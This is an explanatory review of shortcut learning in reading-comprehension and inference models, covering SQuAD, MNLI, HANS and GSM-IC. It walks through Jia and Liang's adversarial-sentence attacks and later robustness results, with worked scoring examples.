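# Shortcuts in reading models: how superficial cues mislead language and vision-language systems

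## What a shortcut is in a model that reads

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on most examples in a dataset but is not the skill the dataset's makers want to test. The rule's cue is the input feature it relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected cases from many fields. In one, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

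Models that read can take shortcuts, such as answering a question by finding the sentence that repeats its words, or labelling two sentences as contradictory because one contains "never". Research on these shortcuts deals mostly with three kinds of model. A fine-tuned encoder is a network, such as BERT, that turns text into numerical representations and that developers then train further, with a small classifier on top, on labelled examples of one task. A large language model is a bigger network that is trained on web-scale data to predict text and can take on a new task from an instruction in its prompt. A vision-language model takes images and text together and produces text.

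Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what the task is for. Matching words is a sensible rule for a search engine but a poor one for a test of reading. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging, though people usually have clear expectations about it. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, instead use "shortcut" for the statistical correlation in the data. Keeping the word for the rule lets us say that a dataset contains a cue without implying that a particular model uses it.

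### Two reading tasks

Reading comprehension is the task of answering a question about a given passage. In the extractive version, the answer is a span, an unbroken run of words from the passage. The best-known extractive dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted each answer in the text. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the correct span for the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity".

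Two people often mark the same answer with slightly different boundaries, so SQuAD uses a lenient score, F1, alongside the strict exact match. In one case, human annotators differed between "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". Suppose the first is the reference answer and a system returns the second. The scorer ignores articles and punctuation, leaving four reference words and two predicted ones. Both predicted words appear in the reference, so precision is 2/2, and they cover half of it, so recall is 2/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is zero. The scorer takes the best F1 over the reference answers for each question and averages over all questions. On the original test set, random guessing scored an F1 of 4.3% and people scored 86.8%. Ho and colleagues note that neural models have since passed the human score on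 the SQuAD leaderboard.

Some of those questions need very little reading. Ho and colleagues give an example that begins "Finding what helps to determine" and then mentions normal faults and thrust faults. A sentence in the passage starts "Finding the key bed" and continues in almost the same words as the question. A system can match the two sentences and copy "the key bed" without any information about what a fault is.

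Rajpurkar and colleagues had tried to prevent this by telling the crowdworkers to use their own words and disabling copying and pasting from the paragraph. Even so, Zhong, Wang and Xing (2022) found in *MRCLens* that for about 80% of SQuAD's development questions, the answer is in the sentence most similar to the question. A rule that picks that sentence still has to find the right words in it, which is harder. A simple baseline in the original SQuAD experiments, which ranked candidate phrases mainly by how many words their sentence shared with the question, reached only 19.7% F1. A working shortcut needs a second cue to narrow the choice, such as the type of answer that "who" or "when" calls for.

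In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels, depending on whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a corpus of 433,000 such pairs, known as MultiNLI or MNLI. The premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely correct, one that was possibly correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Each label therefore covers about a third of the data, and a system that always gives the most frequent label scores 36.5% on the main test set.

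The procedure for writing MNLI's hypotheses left cues in them. One premise reads "You outwitted me", and its contradicting hypothesis is "You have never outwitted me". Negating the premise is a quick way to write a definitely incorrect sentence, and workers did it often enough that negation became a cue for contradiction. Words such as "not", "no" and "never" are the strongest cues in MNLI's hypotheses, according to earlier work that *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) builds on.

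### Why an ordinary test score cannot settle it

Dataset builders usually collect all their examples in one way and then split them at random into a training set and a test set. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Testing on it reveals when a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not when it relies on a shortcut, because whatever made the cue work in the training set also makes it work in the test set.

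Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the position. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout. The network did well on such pictures but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the objects around, so it had learned position. Only out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ systematically from the training set, could show which rule the network had learned.

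If a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers on 3% of the examples that a collection procedure produces, their expected accuracies across all of its examples differ by at most three percentage points. A larger test set from the same source allows a more precise estimate of that gap but does not widen it. Real models also mix rules, so a score of 84% is not enough to determine how many of the correct answers came from cues and how many from working out what the sentences mean.

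*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gives the clearest demonstration on text. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. They then tested the copies on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second. Scores on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with guessing at 50%, a difference between copies that their MNLI scores did not reveal.

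Newer models are much better than BERT at inference of this general kind. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models on newly written NLI pairs that lacked the best-known cues, and the models labelled 93–98% of them correctly. So these models can draw the inference without those cues. MNLI is still a poor measure of inference, though, because a model that follows cues can score about as well on it as one that draws inferences.

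New test material does not always expose a shortcut either. Half of MNLI's genres are absent from the training data and appear only in the "mismatched" test set. The strongest system that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI scored 72.3% on familiar genres and 72.1% on unfamiliar ones. In one sense that is good generalisation, but crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in both sets to essentially the same instructions, so a cue that comes from their writing habits would probably carry over along with any real skill. To expose a shortcut, a test has to change the relation between the cue and the answer.

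### Accuracy with an adversary

One way to change that relation is to alter the test examples on purpose. An adversarial example is an input built to make a model fail although a person would still answer correctly. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, turned the idea into a score for SQuAD. Write p for the passage, q for the question, a for the correct answer, f for the model and D for the test set, and let v be the F1 that the model earns on one example. Standard accuracy is the average:

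Acc(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v((p, q, a), f)

The sum runs over every example in D. Now add an adversary A, a procedure that takes an example and returns an altered one, (p′, q′, a′). Adversarial accuracy is the average score after the alteration:

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

The f inside the brackets is optional because an adversary may not have access to the model. An adversary with access can try several alterations and keep the most damaging one, which brings the score closer to a worst case. An adversary without access can give every model the same altered examples. A model therefore has a separate adversarial accuracy for each adversary, and a high score against a weak attack is little evidence of robustness.

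Jia and Liang set two conditions on a fair adversary. First, a person must still judge a′ to be the correct answer to q′ given p′. Otherwise, a drop in the score may only mean that the answer key is wrong. Second, the new example must stay close to the original, or the score may drop only because the question is harder.

The second condition is looser for text than for images, where a researcher can cap the change to each pixel. No similar cap works for a sentence, because changing one word can reverse its meaning. Jia and Liang avoided this problem by adding a sentence to the end of the passage and leaving the original passage, question and answer unchanged. Their attack cut the average score of sixteen published systems by more than half. Ho and colleagues divide adversarial tests into label-preserved ones, where a′ equals a, and label-changed ones, where a small edit to the passage or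 question makes a different answer correct.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

Adversarial examples first became well known in image recognition, where they expose a different fault from the one that matters most for reading. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an image classifier's output by shifting every pixel value by 0.007, too little for anyone to see. They explain that tiny changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the sum grows by 10.5.

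This is oversensitivity, in which a change that carries no meaning alters the output. The nearest equivalent in language is a paraphrase or a typo, and language models still fail on some of these. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making meaning-preserving edits, lists twelve science questions that a model answered correctly until the tool changed their wording in ways a user might by accident. A separate language model had rated each pair of wordings as equivalent. Because the twelve cases were selected, they show that such flips happen, but not how often. The flips are also easy to miss, because the average accuracy in these experiments could suggest that the edit had no effect.

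Overstability is the opposite fault, in which the meaning changes but the model's answer, or its judgement of a sentence, stays the same. Jia and Liang illustrate it with two sentences, one saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and the other that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. The sentences describe different events, but an overstable model treats them as the same. Asked about Tesla, it may accept the sentence about Tadakatsu because so many of the words match. A shortcut based on shared words produces this error almost by definition, because the cue is still there after the edit and the rule gives the same result.

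Since the two faults are opposites, a test for one can miss the other. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, has a separate subset of questions for each. The scores of its baseline models, all now old, dropped much more on the overstability questions than on the oversensitivity ones.

Newer models still show overstability. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reports tests of six large language models on edited programming tasks. When the researchers deleted large parts of the description but kept the function's name, the models still passed 85% of the time on average. When they kept the name but reversed a key word, such as changing "max" to "min", the models adapted in only 54% of cases. The name was a cue that helps explain both results. It let the models fill in missing detail, which alone would have looked like robustness, but it also kept them doing the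 old task after the task had changed. When a neutral placeholder replaced the name, the models handled missing detail less well but followed the new wording more often.

### How much of a score survives

Researchers can also damage the input, by removing words or shuffling them, and see how much of the score is left. Raw accuracy is awkward for this because guessing already earns something, and on a three-label task it earns a third. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore report retention, the share of its above-chance accuracy that a model keeps:

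R = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

Suppose a model scores 90% on clean NLI pairs and 70% on damaged ones. Chance is 33.3%, so R = 100 × (70 − 33.3) / (90 − 33.3), or about 65. Dividing 70 by 90, without correcting for chance, would give 78 and overstate how much of its performance the model keeps. R is 100 when the damage doesn't lower the score, 0 when the score falls to chance, and negative when it falls below chance. The correction matters less for SQuAD, where random guessing scores near zero.

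Damaged input can also push a language model towards one label, which lowers its accuracy even where useful information remains. With all nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs, and its retention, calculated from raw accuracy, was only 22%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this bias by subtracting each label's average score over all the pairs before picking the highest-scoring label. Retention on the same damaged text was then 49%.

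## Adding a misleading sentence to a passage

Jia and Liang attacked SQuAD models in four ways, each adding a new sentence, s, to the end of the passage, so that the passage, question and answer (p, q, a) become (p + s, q, a). The new sentence may look relevant, but it must not contradict the answer or supply a rival one. Jia and Liang call the choice to place it at the end "somewhat arbitrary", but they avoided the middle because a sentence there can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and the beginning because readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic.

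### How AddSent writes its sentence

The main attack, AddSent, builds the misleading sentence s from the question. Jia and Liang illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

The first step changes the question's meaning. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between English words. It replaces names and numbers with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. A replacement from GloVe should also be the same part of speech. Here "domestic" becomes "foreign" and "ABC" becomes "NBC", so the question becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" An answer to this question doesn't answer the original, so the finished sentence stays compatible with the original answer.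 If the program finds nothing to replace, it leaves the passage unchanged.

The second step is to pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, mostly from the labels that standard language software gives to names and parts of speech, and chose one fake answer for each by hand. The fake answer for any person is "Jeff Dean". The software labelled the real answer to the ABC question only as a proper noun, so its fake answer is "Central Park", the one chosen for proper nouns.

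Step three turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules. One rule takes questions that consist of "what" or "which" followed by a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and turns them into "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]". The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." This sentence is false and rather silly, but it is grammatical and is not about ABC.

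Many raw sentences come out worse than that, so in step four, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, independently correct each one. Three more workers remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that answers the original question. AddSent tries the remaining versions, up to five, on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This requires no access to the model beyond a handful of its answers per question.

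AddOneSent drops that last choice and picks one of the approved sentences at random, so it needs no access to the model at all.

### Searching for words that do damage

AddAny searches for any ten words, grammatical or not, that make the model fail when placed after the passage. It starts with ten random words from a list of the 1,000 most frequent words in a standard collection of English text, then visits the ten positions in random order. At each position, it draws 20 more common words, tries each of them and each word in the question, and keeps the one that lowers the model's performance most.

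AddAny measures how much a word hurts the model by calculating the expected F1 score from the model's probabilities over possible answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and a completely wrong answer 0.3, so its expected F1 is 0.7. If a new word shifts the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the model's final answer stays the same, but the expected F1 falls to 0.6, so the search can keep that word and build on it. If the search used only the final answer, most swaps would appear to have no effect.

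AddAny can take up to about 5,400 queries for a single question. With a ten-word question, there are about 30 candidates for each of ten positions, so one pass takes about 300 queries. The search stops as soon as the model's top answer scores zero. If that hasn't happened after three passes (about 900 queries), AddAny starts four more random sequences and improves all five in parallel for three more passes (about 4,500 queries).

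The fourth attack, AddCommon, runs the same search but excludes the question's words from the candidates. Jia and Liang wanted to test whether they could distract a model without using words from the question.

### How far the scores fell

They tested all four attacks on two neural models from 2016, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, using 1,000 random questions from SQuAD's development set. Each model had a single version and an ensemble version, which combines several copies. The table gives the average F1 of these four systems.

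| Attack | What it adds | What it needs from the model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | nothing | 75.7 |
| AddCommon | ten common words | answer probabilities | 46.1 |
| AddOneSent | a random approved sentence | nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | the most damaging approved sentence | final answers | 31.3 |
| AddAny | ten words, common or from the question | answer probabilities | 6.7 |

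Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve more published models that they had not used while designing it. Across all sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The single-model version of Mnemonic Reader scored highest on the altered passages, with an F1 of 46.6, down from 78.5. Jia and Liang suspect that one of its layers, which relates distant parts of the passage, helped it gather evidence for the true answer. A simple logistic regression baseline fell from 50.4 to 23.2.

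Models that scored higher on the original questions did not always score higher under attack. The BiDAF ensemble fell from 80.0 on the original questions to 34.2 under AddSent, while Dynamic Chunk Reader fell from 69.3 to 37.8.

The averages also include some questions with no inserted sentence, because AddSent returns the original example when no candidate sentence passes the crowdworkers' checks. Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 questions, and AddOneSent adds at most one sentence to each, but TensorFlow's *squad_adversarial* lists 1,787 AddOneSent examples. The file probably holds the 1,000 originals and 787 altered versions. If so, about a fifth of the questions behind the 36.4 average had no misleading sentence. Assuming the sixteen models averaged about 75 on that fifth, they averaged only about 26 on the rest.

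### What the models were matching

Word overlap is the obvious candidate for why the added sentences mislead models, since AddSent builds them from the question. The Tesla example that the previous section used to illustrate overstability shows that overlap can explain only part of the effect.

The passage says that in January 1880 two of Tesla's uncles raised money to help him leave Gospić for Prague. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the inserted sentence is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." Of the question's four content words (city, Tesla, move and 1880), the true sentence contains "Tesla" and "1880", while the inserted sentence contains "city" and, ignoring the ending, "move". Both sentences also contain "to" and "in", so a rule that only counts shared words gives no basis for choosing Prague over Chicago.

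A rule that looks for shared phrases picks the inserted sentence, which gives the wrong answer. The question's "move to" appears almost intact there as "moved to", while the true sentence never has two of the question's words side by side, since "January" comes between "in" and "1880". A rule based on the distance between the question's words and the candidate answer also favors the inserted sentence, where "city" is two words before Chicago. In the true sentence, "Tesla's" is twelve words before Prague.

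AddSent also creates near matches by choosing replacement names and numbers that are close to the originals in GloVe. Like GloVe, neural models represent words as lists of numbers, so 1881 probably comes close to matching 1880 in such a model. To reject Chicago, a model must rule out a sentence with a different name or year, however well everything else fits.

Another of Jia and Liang's examples suggests that near matches can outweigh exact ones. A question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The passage says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, which repeats four of the question's content words. The inserted sentence, "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," repeats only two, "quarterback" and "Bowl". A count of identical words would therefore favor Elway, but the BiDAF ensemble switched its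 answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean after the sentence was added. The words 37, Champ and XXXIV are all close to words in the question, and "quarterback" is right next to the fake answer, while the sentence about Elway doesn't include that word. So the overlap these models used must be something looser than a count of identical words.

The error analysis supports that looser version. Jia and Liang looked only at questions that a model had answered exactly right before the attack, and in 96.6% of the failures the model chose a span in the inserted sentence. This rules out random errors caused by a longer passage. It doesn't yet show that the models chose that sentence because of overlap, since the sentence also contains a fake answer of a suitable type.

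Models stayed correct more often when the original passage repeated the question's wording. Of the questions on which the BiDAF ensemble stayed correct, 41.5% shared an unbroken run of four words with the passage, against 21.0% of those on which it failed. Models also did better on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes and 11.8% of its failures. Jia and Liang attribute this second pattern to the fact that AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. If a question has three content words, changing one removes a third of the new sentence's resemblance to it, but if it has ten, nine still match.

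These are correlations, and long questions may be harder in other ways, but both go in the direction that overlap predicts. In one failure, the question was "How does Kenya curb corruption?", a crowdworker's version of the inserted sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption". The inserted sentence gives no method of curbing anything, so the fake answer can't have caused the error.

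The BiDAF systems choose the start and the end of an answer independently, and sometimes only the end moved into the inserted sentence. The model then returned all the text between the two points. In 5.0% of its failures, the single version gave an answer of more than 29 words, longer than any correct answer in the development set.

AddCommon does not draw on the question's words, but it still lowered the four systems' scores by about 30 points. Some overlap will have remained, because common words such as "in" and "what" also occur in the questions, but that can hardly account for the whole drop. Letting the search use the question's words lowered scores by another 39 points. On these figures, overlap was the larger weakness, but the models also had some other weakness that an extended search could find.

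A model that answers correctly despite the inserted sentence because the true sentence repeats four consecutive words of the question may be using the same word-matching shortcut, which in this case favours the right answer. Some of the 36.4 points that remained under AddSent are therefore probably not evidence of reading either.

### Whether the sentences mislead people

To check that people could still answer correctly, Jia and Liang gave each original and altered passage to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 F1 on the originals and 79.5 under AddSent. This 13.1-point drop is far smaller than the models' but large enough to need explaining.

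Much of the drop in human accuracy comes from how AddSent is scored. The score uses the worst result over up to five versions of the same question, so an ordinary human mistake on any one counts as a failure. Suppose each group of three people answers 3% of questions wrong through carelessness. If five groups answer independently, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, even if everyone ignores the inserted sentence.

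AddOneSent doesn't have this problem because it uses only one version. People scored 89.2 under this attack, a drop of 3.4 points, while the sixteen models averaged 46.6, a drop of nearly 29. When people answered correctly without the inserted sentence but incorrectly with it, their wrong answer came from that sentence in 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the models.

The added sentences also had few faults. Jia and Liang read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures under AddSent and found one added sentence that could count as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven others had small grammatical errors, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

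The evidence on this point is weaker for AddAny, which needs thousands of answers per question, so Jia and Liang could not run it against people. They checked 100 of its word strings by hand and found none that contradicted the correct answer, as one would expect of gibberish. A string of ten unconnected words seems unlikely to fool a reader, but they did not measure this.

### From one model to another

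An attack that exploits a shortcut many models share should also work on models it was not designed for. Jia and Liang tested this by altering passages to mislead each of their four main systems in turn, then giving each set of passages to the other three.

AddSent's passages transferred well between systems. On average, a system scored 31.3 F1 on sentences chosen to fool it and 36.1 on sentences chosen to fool one of the others. Both figures are below the four systems' average of 43.4 under AddOneSent, which does not choose sentences for their effect. A sentence that worked well against Match-LSTM was therefore likely to work well against BiDAF too. This is some of the better evidence for a shared shortcut, since the two architectures differ and the attack used nothing from the second model.

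AddAny's passages transferred far less well between systems. Systems averaged 6.7 on word strings made for them and 51.0 on strings made for another system. The lowest score on another system's strings came from within one family. The single BiDAF fell to 25.0 on strings made for the BiDAF ensemble, while the two Match-LSTM systems stayed near 50. A search that uses thousands of probability readings from one network seems to pick up that network's peculiarities as well as features the networks share. The shared features still have a substantial effect, since 51.0 is about 25 points below the clean score.

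AddAny's figure of 6.7 is at or near the worst case for an attacker who can query the exact model under attack. AddSent's much milder figure is more informative about how this generation of models reads, because it depends less on which model the attack targeted.

### Later models

Every model in the 2017 experiments is now obsolete, but for a while newer models improved less on passages with misleading sentences than their ordinary scores suggested. *QANet* (2018) describes a model with an F1 of 84.6 on SQuAD's test set, higher than any of the sixteen earlier models scored on Jia and Liang's sample. The paper reports that on AddSent and AddOneSent, the model did about as well as Mnemonic Reader, the best of the earlier systems.

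A model trained on AddSent's output can learn to disregard the last sentence of a passage. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) introduced a more varied version, AddSentDiverse, to make such shortcuts harder to learn. They meant it as training data, but researchers have since used it as a test.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, used it that way on more than 9,000 SQuAD questions. They compared encoders fine-tuned on SQuAD with OpenAI large language models given only a few worked examples in the prompt. The figures below are F1 scores, and those for the two GPT models are with three examples.

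| Model | Original passage | With AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.1 | 32.5 |
| DeBERTa | 93.7 | 46.4 |
| LUKE | 95.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 85.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 89.6 | 68.0 |

BERT, which came out after Jia and Liang's study, lost nearly 55 points when one kind of misleading sentence was inserted, while GPT-3.5 lost about 22. GPT-3.5 was no better than the encoders at handling reworded questions. When Chen and colleagues translated the questions into another language and back, BERT and GPT-3.5 both lost between seven and eight points. GPT-3.5's advantage was specific to the misleading sentence, which tests the overstability side of robustness.

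A plausible reason is that nobody had fine-tuned it on SQuAD, where choosing the sentence most like the question often works. But the models also differ in size and many other ways, so the comparison can't establish this. GPT-3 lost about 20 points, and its successor lost slightly more.

Without any worked examples, GPT-3.5 lost only 11 points, but the smaller drop probably doesn't mean it was more robust. Its score on the original passages was just 66.8, and that score varied by about ten points with the wording of the prompt. A model that replies in full sentences gets a low F1 even on the original passages, so its score has less room to fall when a misleading sentence is added.

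The most recent AddSent results are for very small models. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, fine-tuned two sizes of the ELECTRA encoder on SQuAD. Exact match fell from 78.2% to 54.0% for the version with 14 million parameters, and from 85.5% to 68.9% for the one with 110 million. *Power in Numbers* (2024) reports a steeper fall for the small version, whose score halved when one adversarial sentence was added.

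The milder result may be partly due to the scoring. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's breakdown by type of reasoning covers 3,560 examples, the size of the full released AddSent file. That file includes several versions of many questions and apparently the unaltered originals. Jia and Liang counted only the most damaging version of each question. Averaging over the entire file is an easier test, so its results aren't directly comparable with theirs.

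The same study attributes only about a fifth of ELECTRA-small's errors to the inserted sentence, compared with the 96.6% that Jia and Liang reported in 2017. Most of that gap could come from how the errors were counted rather than from a change in how models read. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh counted all errors, including those on questions the model would have got wrong anyway, while Jia and Liang counted only answers that the attack had turned from right to wrong. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's breakdown also conflicts with the rest of their study. It lists 2,089 errors in 3,560 examples, which implies an accuracy of 41%, but the study reports 54% elsewhere.

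There appear to be no published AddSent results for large language models released in 2025 or 2026. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its 22-point loss is not an estimate for current systems, which may well do much better. The closest recent tests measure somewhat different things.

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced passages in SQuAD and other datasets with versions that Wikipedia's editors had produced. They tested 42 models, including GPT-4o. The edits had little effect on fine-tuned encoders on SQuAD, where the largest relative drop was 3.06%. Large language models also struggled with sets of questions chosen because encoders had failed them, so the two kinds of model shared some errors.

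The location of an edit seemed to matter more than its type. The sentence with the answer was unedited in 71.5% of the cases where encoders stayed right, but in only 34.5% of those where they went wrong. AddSent shows nearly the opposite pattern, because it causes errors by adding a sentence and never changes the one with the answer. Ordinary editing rarely produces a sentence that imitates the question, so the small performance drops Wu and colleagues found are weak evidence of how the same models would handle one that did.

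More direct evidence on wording comes from medicine. *EXCISE* (2026) describes tests on two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, small by current standards. The models answered multiple-choice questions about patients whose descriptions already contained a distractor. The researchers then added a distractor from another question, chosen to share no content word with any answer option. They treated words with the same first five letters, such as "fracture" and "fractured", as the same word.

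Blocking the added sentence changed the model's answer in 10–14% of questions, hardly more than the 8–10% for blocking an ordinary sentence from the case. Blocking the question's own distractor changed the answer in 31–42%. The mere presence of a misplaced sentence therefore has little effect, but a well-matched one can still change a fairly recent model's answer. However, the added sentence came from another patient's case, so it was probably less relevant in content as well as different in wording.

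A fair test of a current model with AddSent would need new sentences, because Jia and Liang's have been public since 2017 and may have been in the web text the model was trained on. Crowdworkers would not have to do every check on the new sentences. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether added material would change the correct answer, which is roughly what the last three workers did in AddSent.

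Scoring is harder to settle because chat models rarely reply with only an answer span. Wu and colleagues therefore accepted any response that contained a correct answer. This rule works for edited Wikipedia passages, but under AddSent a model could answer the Tesla question with both Prague and Chicago and still be marked correct.

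## Word overlap and irrelevant details in other reading tasks

AddSent gives a model a second sentence to choose from, so its results don't show whether word overlap also misleads a model without that choice. Natural language inference can show this because the model judges only one hypothesis against one premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS dataset (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test this.

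### Guessing that one sentence entails another

HANS targets three rules that would let a model label a pair as entailment without understanding the sentences. The lexical overlap rule treats a hypothesis as entailed if all its words appear in the premise, in any order. The subsequence rule requires those words to be an unbroken run in the premise, and the constituent rule requires them to form a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. For each rule, the table gives one pair it labels correctly and one it labels incorrectly, with BERT's accuracy on all pairs of each type.

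| Rule | Rule is right | BERT | Rule is wrong | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | 95% | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 16% |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | 99% | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 4% |
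| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | 98% | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 16% |

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule works and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from each. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would score about 50%. BERT, which had scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, averaged about 55% on HANS. It labelled nearly every pair entailment rather than guessing at random. Three older models did no better overall and scored at most 11% on any group of pairs where a rule fails.

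Training on MNLI reinforces these rules because they usually predict the correct label. Among the training pairs that fit the lexical overlap rule, 2,158 have the label it predicts and 261 do not, so the rule is right 89% of the time. The other two rules are right about 95% of the time. Even the exceptions are weak evidence against the overlap rule, because in 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label those pairs correctly by learning a second shortcut, that such a negation means contradiction, while keeping the first.

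HANS is also hard for people. Crowdworkers scored 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues dropped more than half of them for missing at least one of ten very easy control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers were about as accurate on entailed pairs (75%) as on the rest (77%), so the three rules probably did not cause their mistakes.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to BERT's training data, its accuracy on HANS rose to 100% on both entailment and non-entailment pairs. In a further experiment, they left passive premises that entail their hypotheses out of the added data but kept those that don't, and BERT scored 0% on the type they had left out. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment.

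The table shows results for single copies of models from 2019 or earlier. Its exact percentages depend partly on luck, because scores on swapped subjects and objects varied widely in the earlier experiment with 100 copies of BERT. Large language models are far better at inference in general, and they scored high on the new pairs that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave them. They would probably succeed on HANS too, but those scores don't measure this, because the new pairs lacked the best-known cues, whereas HANS contains a cue that points to the wrong answer.

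### Using every number in a maths problem

Arithmetic word problems in benchmarks such as GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school problems, rarely include information that the solution doesn't need. A model can therefore do well by using every number in the problem and choosing the operations from the surrounding words.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 fairly easy GSM8K problems, just before the question. In one, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The extra sentence says that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. The answer is 24 with or without it. (The sentence also makes him 14 when Claire was born, but that doesn't affect the sum.)

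The researchers generated 58,052 altered problems by adding different sentences to the originals. They called this dataset GSM-IC and used a sample of 4,000. Their main model was Codex, an early OpenAI model. Given one example solved step by step, Codex solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every altered version for only 6% of the original problems.

That last figure is a harsh measure because it requires a model to solve every version of a problem, and the sample has about 40 versions of each. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, with its errors falling at random, would solve all 40 versions of only 13% of the problems (0.95⁴⁰). The drop from 95% to 72.4% better indicates how often a distractor causes an error.

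Added sentences lowered accuracy more when they resembled the original problem, as in AddSent. Codex solved 63.1% of problems when the added sentence was on the same topic and 80.7% when it was about something else, such as a shoe size. Accuracy was 68.3% when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem ("Jeanne's father") and 76.6% when it mentioned a stranger. The size of the number in the added sentence mattered less.

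Only some of the wrong answers use the irrelevant number. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With one style of prompt, Codex took ten months as the interval for the soap and answered $960. With another, it multiplied $8 by 12 and got $96, without using the ten. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found the same two kinds of damage using distractors that they could control precisely. Irrelevant context affected both the steps that models chose and the accuracy of their arithmetic.

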